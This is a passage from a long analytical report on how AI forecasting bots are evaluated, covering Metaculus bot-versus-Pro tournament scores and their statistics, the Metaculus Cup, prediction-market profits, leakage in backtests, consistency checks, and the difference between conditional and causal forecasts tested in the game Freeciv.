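Here p is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and g is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities for it. Suppose three bots give an event 50%, 60% and 80%, and a fourth gives it 70%. The geometric mean of the first three is 62.1%, so the fourth bot scores 11.9 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the first three bots gave the actual outcome 50%, 40% and 20%, the fourth gave it 30%, and the fourth scores −13.1. Zero means average accuracy for that group of competitors, so scoring 15 is easier against weak bots than against strong ones. The tournament uses each forecaster's answer when the question closes.

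The head-to-head score applies the same idea to two forecasters. If the event happens, it is

100 × ln(p_bot / p_pro).

If the bots give 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score −15.4 if the event happens. If it does not happen, the formula compares 40% with 30% and the bots score 28.8. When the right probability is 70%, the bots' average loss is therefore 0.7 × 15.4 − 0.3 × 28.8, or about 2.2 points. By the same calculation, an average of −1.25 corresponds to saying 62.5% every time the right probability is 70%, and an average of −20 corresponds to saying 39%.

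Confident mistakes greatly reduce a forecaster's score. If the bots give an event a 2% chance, the Pros give it 20%, and it happens, the bots score −230 on that question. Over a season of 99 shared questions, that one answer lowers the bots' average by 2.3 points.

### The gap in 2026

Wilson (2026) reported the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. Metaculus chose a team of the ten bots that ranked highest on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

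The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros. The table shows this beside every other season with a comparison.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
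| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first four seasons show no improvement, and Metaculus notes that the true score might have been −15 throughout. The change between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap, since everyone's forecasts are similar when the answer is fairly obvious, but they would have shrunk the spread of the scores as well as the average. The average shrank far more than the spread, from about half a standard deviation in 2025 to less than a tenth of one in spring 2026.

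For the summer season, Wilson reported a score of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Those figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row. The standard error in spring was 1.8, so the summer score, though closer to zero, is a less precise estimate of the true gap. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1.0, with an interval of −4.1 to 2.1. A Pro lead as large as the one in 2025 is no longer credible, but either side could still have a small lead.

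This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. But it covers only short-range questions, as Good Judgment points out. Every spring question resolved between January and May 2026.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the shared spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, possibly because the Pros were more confident. If the Pros give 95% and the bots 90%, the Pros gain 5.4 points when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. If such events happened 93% of the time, the Pros would win on most questions but only break even on points. The number of wins is therefore a poor measure of which side forecasts better.

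Pros did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten finished ahead of every bot, and in summer four did. However, Metaculus ranks individuals by total points, and bots sometimes miss questions because of technical faults. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points in spring but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. By average score it would have come fifth, behind four Pros, though with a very wide margin of error. Total points are a reasonable measure for a buyer who needs an answer every time, but they mix reliability with forecasting skill.

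The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The numeric score may also be partly due to the website's interface, because a bot can submit an exact probability for every possible value, while a person has to shape a curve on a screen. Some developers had used this to put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without predicting the outcome any better, until Metaculus changed the format of the affected questions.

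### How many questions a small gap requires

The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. For 99 questions, this implies a standard error of 1.82 and a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The usual formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true gap is

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation and d is the gap. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance that the test detects the gap. A gap of 5 points needs about 100 questions, which is what Metaculus has. A gap of 1.25 points needs about 1,650. With roughly 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take five and a half years, by which time nobody would be using the same bots.

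Even 1,650 questions is probably too few. The formula assumes the questions are independent, but several may depend on the same war or the same oil price. The standard deviation also varies from season to season. It was about 42 in the second quarter of 2025 and, if the Pros again answered about 100 questions, about 32 in summer 2026. With a standard deviation of 32, detecting a gap of 1.25 would take more than 5,000 questions.

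Metaculus warns that its spring result should not be confused with a tie. As with ForecastBench, showing parity would require the 90% interval to fit inside a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would have passed, since its 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8. The summer result would have narrowly failed, despite being closer to zero. But a 5-point margin is generous, because it would allow the bots to say 55% whenever the right answer was 70%, and that difference might matter to a ministry deciding whether to prepare for a flood. A margin of 2 points would be more useful, but neither season had enough questions to meet it.

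### What team size and scaffolds add

The best single bot of spring 2026 scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the differences among them were too small to distinguish from noise. Teams of more than ten bots scored worse, with scores levelling off at about 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. Adding forecasters stops helping when the new ones are much weaker than the existing ones. The strong bots may also make many of the same mistakes, since they rely on similar models. In a Metaculus survey of bot developers, the ten best-placed respondents from outside the company had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for the final forecast. An agency that buys ten forecasting tools may therefore get far fewer than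 ten independent opinions.

A good scaffold used to matter less than a good model. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run a standard prompt on different models. One of these bots came first in the first quarter of 2025, and the best came second of 96 in the next quarter. The best standard bot then fell to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concluded from its autumn survey that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses the latest models.

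The size of the difference is still uncertain. The estimate of nine months of model progress is based on the five best of more than a hundred bots in autumn 2025, so some of their lead was probably luck. A typical scaffold adds less, and many add nothing.

It is also unclear which parts of a scaffold help. Metaculus (2026) reported several promising habits among prize winners in its autumn survey. Those who capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum had better scores (correlation 0.48), as did those who carefully calculated how often similar events had happened before (0.38). In the spring survey, the correlations for these two habits were −0.03 and 0.02. The samples differ, because the autumn figures cover only winners, but the results give developers little reason to rely on either habit.

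The spring survey tested 33 features on about 40 bots. Four had p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Even a significant correlation would not show that a feature improved the forecasts, since developers who spend more time on their bots may also choose different features.

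Metaculus's own bots provide better evidence, because Metaculus can change one thing at a time. It ran eight pairs of bots, and the two bots in each pair differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The bot with more reasoning did better in all eight pairs. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times, but the pairs were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 improved a lot with more reasoning, from 4.6 to 11.3 points. Eleven other bots all used one model with different search arrangements, and no search provider was clearly best.

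Metaculus has also tried recalibrating the bots' stated probabilities by fitting a curve to their past record, which improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two earlier seasons. It also tried to improve the prompt by tuning it so that GPT-4.1's forecasts would match the community's more closely. The tuned prompt produced less accurate forecasts in the live autumn tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original.

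### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal competition in which people and bots enter as individuals. On 5 September 2026 a bot won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. Other bots came second and fifth, and people third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

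This was a milestone, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams. The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck has a large effect on the results. In the spring FutureEval comparison, the best bot's average over 94 questions had a margin of error of six points. If scores varied as much from question to question, the margin over fifty questions would be more than eight points. Only 11 points separated the best Pro in that comparison from the individual in 20th place. A forecaster can therefore finish far above or below where a longer contest would put them.

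Rankings changed a lot between earlier Cups. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. By July, partway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to about 40th.

How often a bot wins depends on how many bots enter as well as how skilled they are. Suppose ten bots and ten people are all equally good and better than everyone else. A bot would win half the time, and bots would take at least three of the top five places half the time. If developers entered twenty more bots of the same quality, a bot would win three-quarters of the time, even though no bot had improved. The FutureEval comparison avoids this problem by using separate questions to choose its bot team.

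The human competitors also differ, since Metaculus selects its Pros for their record, while Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for the longest time, so revising a forecast as soon as news arrives helps, and a program can do that at any hour. This is an advantage in a tool that has to watch for trouble, but it is not the same as making a better forecast from the same information. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes the bots' recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions.

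Headlines about rank can also mislead. Most entrants in the spring Cup answered few of the questions, so they had little chance to collect points. One of Metaculus's standard bots came 33rd of all 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%, but it also came 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). A second win for a bot would be more persuasive if the same few bots stayed near the top.

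### Trading profits

AI forecasters have also made money on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the American market Kalshi. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

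Market prices are hard to beat, and traders lose money when they are wrong. But the public mostly hears about the winners. A trader who loses $35 has nothing newsworthy to report, and a company that sells forecasts has little reason to publicise a bad year. A tournament avoids this bias by listing every entrant's score.

Preseen's profit, about 55,000 times the original stake, does not prove skill. With fair bets and no skill, no betting strategy can produce such a gain more often than once in 55,000 attempts. But millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, and if a million of them had kept staking everything they had, up to 18 could be expected to match this return by luck. Few people bet like that, so skill is still the more likely explanation. Preseen's bots also came second and fifth among the 173 in the spring FutureEval tournament, which is better evidence of skill because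 Metaculus set the questions and scored everyone.

FutureSearch's 6% is harder to interpret. A gain of $6,000 could come from hundreds of small bets that mostly went well or from one large successful bet. To judge it, an outsider would need the full list of trades, the risk taken on each, and a trading account that FutureSearch had named before trading began.

Even a verified profit does not show general forecasting ability, because traders choose their questions and need to find only a few wrong prices. A ministry needs forecasts on whatever it is worried about. Astral Codex Ten also argues that much of the advantage is speed, since a program can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find one mispriced contract. The Preseen founder said he could not repeat his return because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar programs were now competing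 for the rest.

His co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Prices would then already reflect good AI forecasts, so profits could fall even as the forecasts improved.

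## Tests on past events and tests of consistency

Live tournaments are too slow for everyday development. A developer who changes a bot's search method in January may not find out until May whether its forecasts improved, and a gap as small as the one between Metaculus's bots and Pros could take years to measure. A backtest runs the bot on events that have already happened and can produce thousands of scores in a day. The developer can also test two versions that differ in only one way on the same questions. According to Hindustan Times, start-ups give their bots snapshots of old data and rerun past questions as often as they like, in effect wiping the bot's memory each time.

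Nobody who lived through 2024 can forecast it afresh, so a backtest has to compare the AI system with forecasts that people made at the time. Developers can withhold recent documents from the system, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. This is one of several causes of leakage, where a forecaster has information about the outcome that it isn't supposed to have.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

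A model's training data may run later than its developer states. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's knowledge, and the model at first answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that, when told its knowledge ran to November, the model gave the correct date of 15 November, which wasn't public until 8 November. The model may have guessed the day, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting, so the answer doesn't prove that its training data ran past October.

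The safest remedy is to use only events after the model's release. But companies now release models sooner after training ends and replace them sooner, so the usable period is shrinking. If a model came out three months ago, such a backtest can't include any forecast made six months ahead.

Search engines can also give a tool information from after the forecast date. In a backtest, the developer restricts the tool's search results to pages from before that date. Page dates are unreliable, because websites update old pages without changing the date and surround old articles with new headlines and comments. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages dated January to September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

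Even correctly dated pages can reveal the outcome, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. There would have been no reason for a search in 2018 to rank it so high.

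Filtering out pages that mention later events can still bias a test. Suppose an article from March said that a candidate was sure to lose, and in November its editors added that she had won. The filter removes the whole page, including the wrong prediction that would have misled a forecaster in March. The test therefore overstates how well the tool would have worked at the time. It is better to search an archive saved at the time, with a simple word-matching method that was not trained on later events.

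People who write questions with hindsight can also leak the answers. Some researchers have a language model turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked before the event. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster in October would have put the probability close to zero, but anyone who knew that the questions came from the news would answer yes. Questions drawn from the news also miss some outcomes. If a company closes in the spring, few people write about its autumn revenue, so the test is unlikely to include a question about that revenue, which would be zero.

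*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test of how much such questions give away. A small language model from 2021 was trained on part of one news-based dataset. It received no articles and could not have known the outcomes, but it answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would get 50%, it got only 55% and 59% right. Most of its success on the news questions must therefore have come from their wording.

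The last way a test can give away answers is by including only questions that have already resolved. One dataset asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, but included only questions that had resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of that dataset's questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another dataset was trivial for the same reason. If a tool has a Brier score of 0.18 on the other questions and answers the trivial tenth perfectly, its overall score falls to 0.162. That improvement is almost as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best AI entry on ForecastBench in October 2025. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed.

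None of this proves that leakage inflated any particular result, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* acknowledges. Rankings may also stay the same if leakage helps every system equally. This is a reason to trust a backtest more for comparing two versions of a tool than for comparing a tool with people, who got no help from leaks. But whether leakage helps both versions equally depends on what the developer changed. A version that runs ten searches per question will find more leaked pages than one that runs two, so it may look better even if the extra searches wouldn't help on live questions.

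### Many scores can depend on one event

Thousands of scores also provide less evidence than their number suggests if the questions depend on the same event. Suppose a backtest starts just before an election that either party is equally likely to win, and asks about 100 policies. Each policy has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. A tool that accounts for both outcomes gives every policy 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. A tool that assumes the first party will win gives every policy 80%, and its expected score is 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. Its average of 0.34 is much worse than 0.25. But if another tool assumes the other party will win, one of these two tools will almost certainly rank first.

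Adding policies to the test would not help, because the ranking would still depend on one election. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends several backtests with different starting dates, so that the election's outcome is uncertain in only one of them.

Tests can also record outcomes wrongly. When researchers use an AI search tool to settle thousands of questions, it gets roughly 1–5% of them wrong. Under a logarithmic score like Metaculus's, a few wrong outcomes are enough to reward caution. If 5% of outcomes are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a forecaster gets the best score by keeping every forecast between 9% and 91%. A developer who tunes a tool on such a test would teach it to avoid forecasts near 0 or 100% even when it has good reason to be nearly certain.

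Training a model on past questions creates another leak. A model that has learned who won an election can easily infer who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model has always learned about events up to just before each question, so it practices only short-range forecasts.

### A claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, claimed that language models were already superhuman forecasters. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the site's human crowd. They used a filter to remove articles that obviously contained later information.

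Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, reported that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions. He also raised the problem of the cutoff date of GPT-4o, the model Phan's system used. Other critics pointed out that Google's dates are unreliable, and that the system beat the crowd only after the researchers had recalibrated its probabilities but not the crowd's. Before recalibration, its score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

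The lead was so small that a little leakage could explain it. An average difference of 0.0018 per question adds up to 0.32 over 177 questions. If leaked information raised the system's forecast from 50% to 90% on two events that happened, its total score would improve by 0.48, more than the whole lead.

Live tests soon provided evidence against the 2024 claim. The best bots lost clearly to the Pros in Metaculus's tournament that quarter, and in May 2026 much newer plain models had still not passed the site's crowd. The claim was therefore probably premature by well over a year, though the best scaffolded bots have since come close to the Pros.

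A later technical report, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), made a more careful claim. It described the ForecastBench results of a system that combines several AI agents as statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. On questions from two past rounds, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. The researchers checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system from market prices.

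The same report introduced a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, on which the system did slightly worse than the market price. Combining the two forecasts did better than the price alone, which suggests that the system had information or reasoning that traders had missed. Such a system would be valuable to a ministry even if it were worse than the market on its own. However, a small amount of leakage would produce the same pattern, because a system with occasional access to the answers will improve almost any forecast it is combined with.

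Eight months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that other systems had likely reached parity on live questions. The backtest may therefore have been right or only slightly early. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, calls for a live contest in which AI systems and superforecasters get the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which would supply the superforecasters, but the conditions are sensible. A backtest can use the same questions and scoring rules, but it can't guarantee that both sides have the same information.

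### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times's 2026 backtest covered US interest-rate decisions at meetings from November 2024 onwards. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper took precautions against the AI system knowing later events. The system relied on market prices and did about as well as the market. The Financial Times concluded that it lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

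That conclusion may be correct, but the period covers only about 14 decisions, and markets usually predict them well. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study of one such market. Suppose the market gives the right outcome a 95% chance before 13 meetings and a 5% chance before one other. The 13 meetings add 0.03 to its total Brier score, and the one it got wrong adds 0.90. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on who had doubted the market before that one meeting.

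The superforecasters' record has the same limitation. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that an earlier Financial Times analysis found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024–2025. This is encouraging, but the markets' error was already very small, so the improvement was too. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is a more revealing case. Futures markets moved towards pricing in no more rate rises, but Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has reason to pick its best example, but a test would need cases like this to separate judgement from copying. The 2026 backtest started too late to include the 2023 case.

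### Checking forecasts against one another

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers only with each other, so they avoid the wait for outcomes and the risk of leakage. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. If it will bet at those odds, a bettor can sell it one ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the event happens, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.10 and pays out 1 whatever happens, keeping 0.10.

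Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They imagine a market maker who starts from the model's probabilities and changes the price as the bettor trades, and they calculate the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event and its negation, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

where a is the probability of the event and b the probability of its negation. If a is 60% and b is 50%, V is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. It is less than 0.10 because the price moves against the bettor. If a is 89% and b is 1%, the total is again ten points away from 100%, but V is 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense, because the model has in effect said both that there is an 11% chance of the event not happening and that there is a 1% chance.

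The researchers devised ten checks and ran them on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. Some questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, and others were written from news articles. The researchers then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for six of the checks. A positive number means less consistent models tended to make less accurate forecasts. The last column shows whether a forecaster who always says 50% would pass the check.

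| Relation that must hold | Platform questions | News questions | Always 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
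| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

Consistency tracked accuracy fairly well overall, but some checks were nearly useless for predicting it. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, and on the news questions, the three it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. A check may be a poor measure of skill if a lazy answer can easily pass it.

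Paleka and colleagues calculated many correlations, so the highest, 0.92, is probably due partly to luck. They tested only eight models, some in more than one version. With about a dozen forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Consistency and forecasting accuracy are also related partly because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those for the combined checks. A second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

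The researchers then tried to improve forecasts with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass these checks might therefore get a tool that looks more trustworthy but forecasts no better.

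Consistency only requires a forecaster's probabilities to agree with one another, so a consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Suppose the right probability of a flood is 60%. One tool puts the probability of a flood at 10%, of no flood at 90%, of an evacuation if there is a flood at 50%, and of both a flood and an evacuation at 5%. These probabilities are consistent, but the flood forecast is 50 points too low, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.25. Another tool gives 65% for a flood and 45% for no flood. These are inconsistent because they add up to 110%, but each is only five points off, which worsens its expected score by only 0.0025, so a ministry would be much better off using this tool.

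Failing a check is more informative than passing one, because a failure proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. In 2024 o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Current systems are probably better. *Telling the Future* reports that they now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability. An official can try the harder checks in a few minutes on the ministry's own questions, including those that will not resolve for years.

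## Conditional, causal and long-range forecasts

A minister considering a fuel tax wants to know what will happen if she introduces it. Most questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments are only about what will happen. But Telling the Future points out that decision-makers also need to know what would make an event more or less likely.

A plain forecast gives the probability of a recession next year. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a recession given that the government introduces a new tax. It is right if recessions follow such taxes at the forecast rate, whether or not the taxes cause them. A causal forecast gives the probability of a recession if this government were to introduce the tax, with everything up to that moment unchanged. A minister comparing her options needs causal forecasts, but it is easy to give her conditional ones by mistake.

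### A victory that changes nothing

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the mistake with an election. Voters may turn to a party because the economy is bad, and the economy may then stay bad whoever wins. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is bad at election time. A bad economy raises party A's chance of winning from 30% to 80%. It also raises the chance of a bad economy two years later from 20% to 70%, whoever wins. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 such elections.

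| Economy at the election | Result | Elections | Bad economy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | A wins | 400 | 280 |
| Bad | A loses | 100 | 70 |
| Good | A wins | 150 | 30 |
| Good | A loses | 350 | 70 |

A bad economy follows 310 of A's 550 victories (56%) and 140 of its 450 defeats (31%). Both conditional forecasts are correct, but electing A does not cause the 25-point difference in risk. If a coin toss chose the winner, a bad economy would follow 45% of the time whether A won or lost.

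The two kinds of forecast average the same probabilities with different weights:

P(Y | A) = Σ P(e | A) × P(Y | A, e)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(e) × P(Y | A, e)

Here Y is a bad economy later, e is the state of the economy at the election, and do(A) means that someone makes A win. The conditional forecast gives a bad starting economy a weight of 73%, because 400 of A's 550 victories happen when the economy starts out bad. The causal forecast gives it a weight of 50%. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* also distinguishes between observing something and doing it.

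Scoring forecasts against events makes the problem worse because it rewards the conditional answer. If forecasters must give a probability for each result and the organisers score only the forecast for the result that happens, a forecaster who says 45% for both will have a Brier score about 0.016 worse than one who says 56% and 31%. That is roughly the gap between superforecasters and the best AI entries on ForecastBench in March 2026. A leaderboard of conditional forecasts could therefore rank the better adviser lower.

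FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5, a current model, for a conditional forecast of a disaster, caused mainly by AI, that does more than $1 billion of damage. The model put the probability at 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training advanced AI before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it did not. It gave the legislation a 1.5% chance, reasoning that only a severe shock could get it passed so quickly and that such a shock would probably involve the damage in question. It did not think that a pause would cause disasters. This is a sensible answer to the question, but an official who saw only the 62% and 8% would wrongly conclude that a pause makes a disaster more likely.

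Some proposals would give such numbers legal force. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests that regulators act on AI forecasts, such as the probability of a biological disaster within 12 months given that a company deploys its model. If companies deploy only the models they have found to be safe, that probability will be low, and regulators could learn little from it about what would happen if a company deployed a model that had failed its checks.

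### Turning conditional forecasts into causal ones

Randomising the decision is the most reliable remedy. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, proposes that a decision-maker roll a 20-sided die after people have made their conditional bets. On a 20, the decision is made by coin toss and the bets count. Otherwise everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker is free to choose, and may follow the market. Since bets count only when the decision is random, bettors have no reason to consider what a decision would reveal about the circumstances behind it. This might work for small grants, but nobody would want it for a military decision. In 2022 one market implied that a nuclear launch was 3.3 times as likely if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The zone itself could have been dangerous, or declaring one could have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive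 in general.

Asking about a decision next month and an outcome in two years takes less work. Because the outcome comes later, it can't have caused the decision, but something else may still have caused both, as the economy does in the election example.

Forecasters can also make a separate forecast for each state of the world and average them using the causal weights. Astral Codex Ten notes that ten yes-or-no variables would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, which is far too many for people but manageable for a program. This works perfectly in the election example because the economy is the only common cause and everyone knows its state. If forecasters had only an indicator of the economy that was right 80% of the time, averaging over it would reduce the false effect only from 25 points to 18. Adding variables can also make the estimate worse. If A's victory would bring tariffs that damage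 the economy, comparing only cases with the same tariffs would hide the damage. Someone therefore has to decide which variables come before the decision and which follow from it, since more computing power does not settle that question.

FutureSearch uses a simpler method for its commercial tool. It instructs the program to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon, and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. The company says this works only if a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants usually meet these conditions, but an act of Congress does not, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed its own example of the pause. Its evidence for the method is the program's record on ordinary questions and the company's impression of the program's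 reasoning, neither of which measures whether the predicted effects are right.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tests

Conditional forecasts are slow to test because only the branch that happens can be scored. If a law has a 1.5% chance of passing, researchers would need about 67 similar questions to expect to score one forecast for the case where the law passes. FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, which spoke to people there. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement. In 2026 they thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. This account is second-hand and gives no figures,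 and the models tested are old, but FRI was planning a new experiment.

For causal forecasts, FRI uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop each game at turn 60 and give forecasters a report of about 300 lines with maps. The questions are about turns 90 to 270, such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To measure an effect, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the program play on. They have tried two changes, making a civilisation a republic and giving it 500 gold.

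They compared each model's original forecast with the one it made after learning of the change, scoring both on the changed game. All nine models forecast better on average with the information, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the models adjusted their forecasts in a useful direction, though this does not show that they got the size of the effect right.

A control experiment is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the change to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and they don't explain how this result fits with the average gains. Perhaps they scored these forecasts against the unchanged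 game, where any reaction to the republic would count as an error.

The pilot also scores each forecast against a single continuation of the game. Suppose a change raises the chance of some event from 40% to 50%. If luck in the two games is independent, 30% of the time the event will happen only in the changed game, and 20% of the time only in the original. Detecting the effect reliably would take nearly 400 replays of each version. A computer can run that many, and Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against the event's frequency over many replays.

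### From a game to politics

Astral Codex Ten accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between plain, conditional and causal forecasting should differ between the two. Some evidence suggests that plain forecasting skill carries over. Across 30 models, scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts of turn 90 and 0.17 for turn 210. Some of this agreement reflects general ability, since scores in the game also correlated at 0.48 with a broad index of AI capabilities.

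No one has yet shown that causal skill carries over from the game to real policy questions, and it may not. In the game, the researchers tell the model that they have changed one thing, so there is no common cause to untangle. When an official asks about a tax, the model has to separate the tax's effects from the effects of whatever led governments to adopt such taxes. Freeciv could test this skill too. Civilisations that become republics on their own may already be richer than the others, so a model should forecast differently when it learns that a civilisation became a republic than when it learns that researchers made it one. FRI has defined such a test but hasn't yet released the games for it.

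Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer players that follow scripts. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against these players may not transfer to adaptive, human-like adversaries. Companies, for example, may respond to a new tax by lobbying against it, moving abroad or finding a loophole, and these responses often determine whether a policy works.

### Measured effects in the real world

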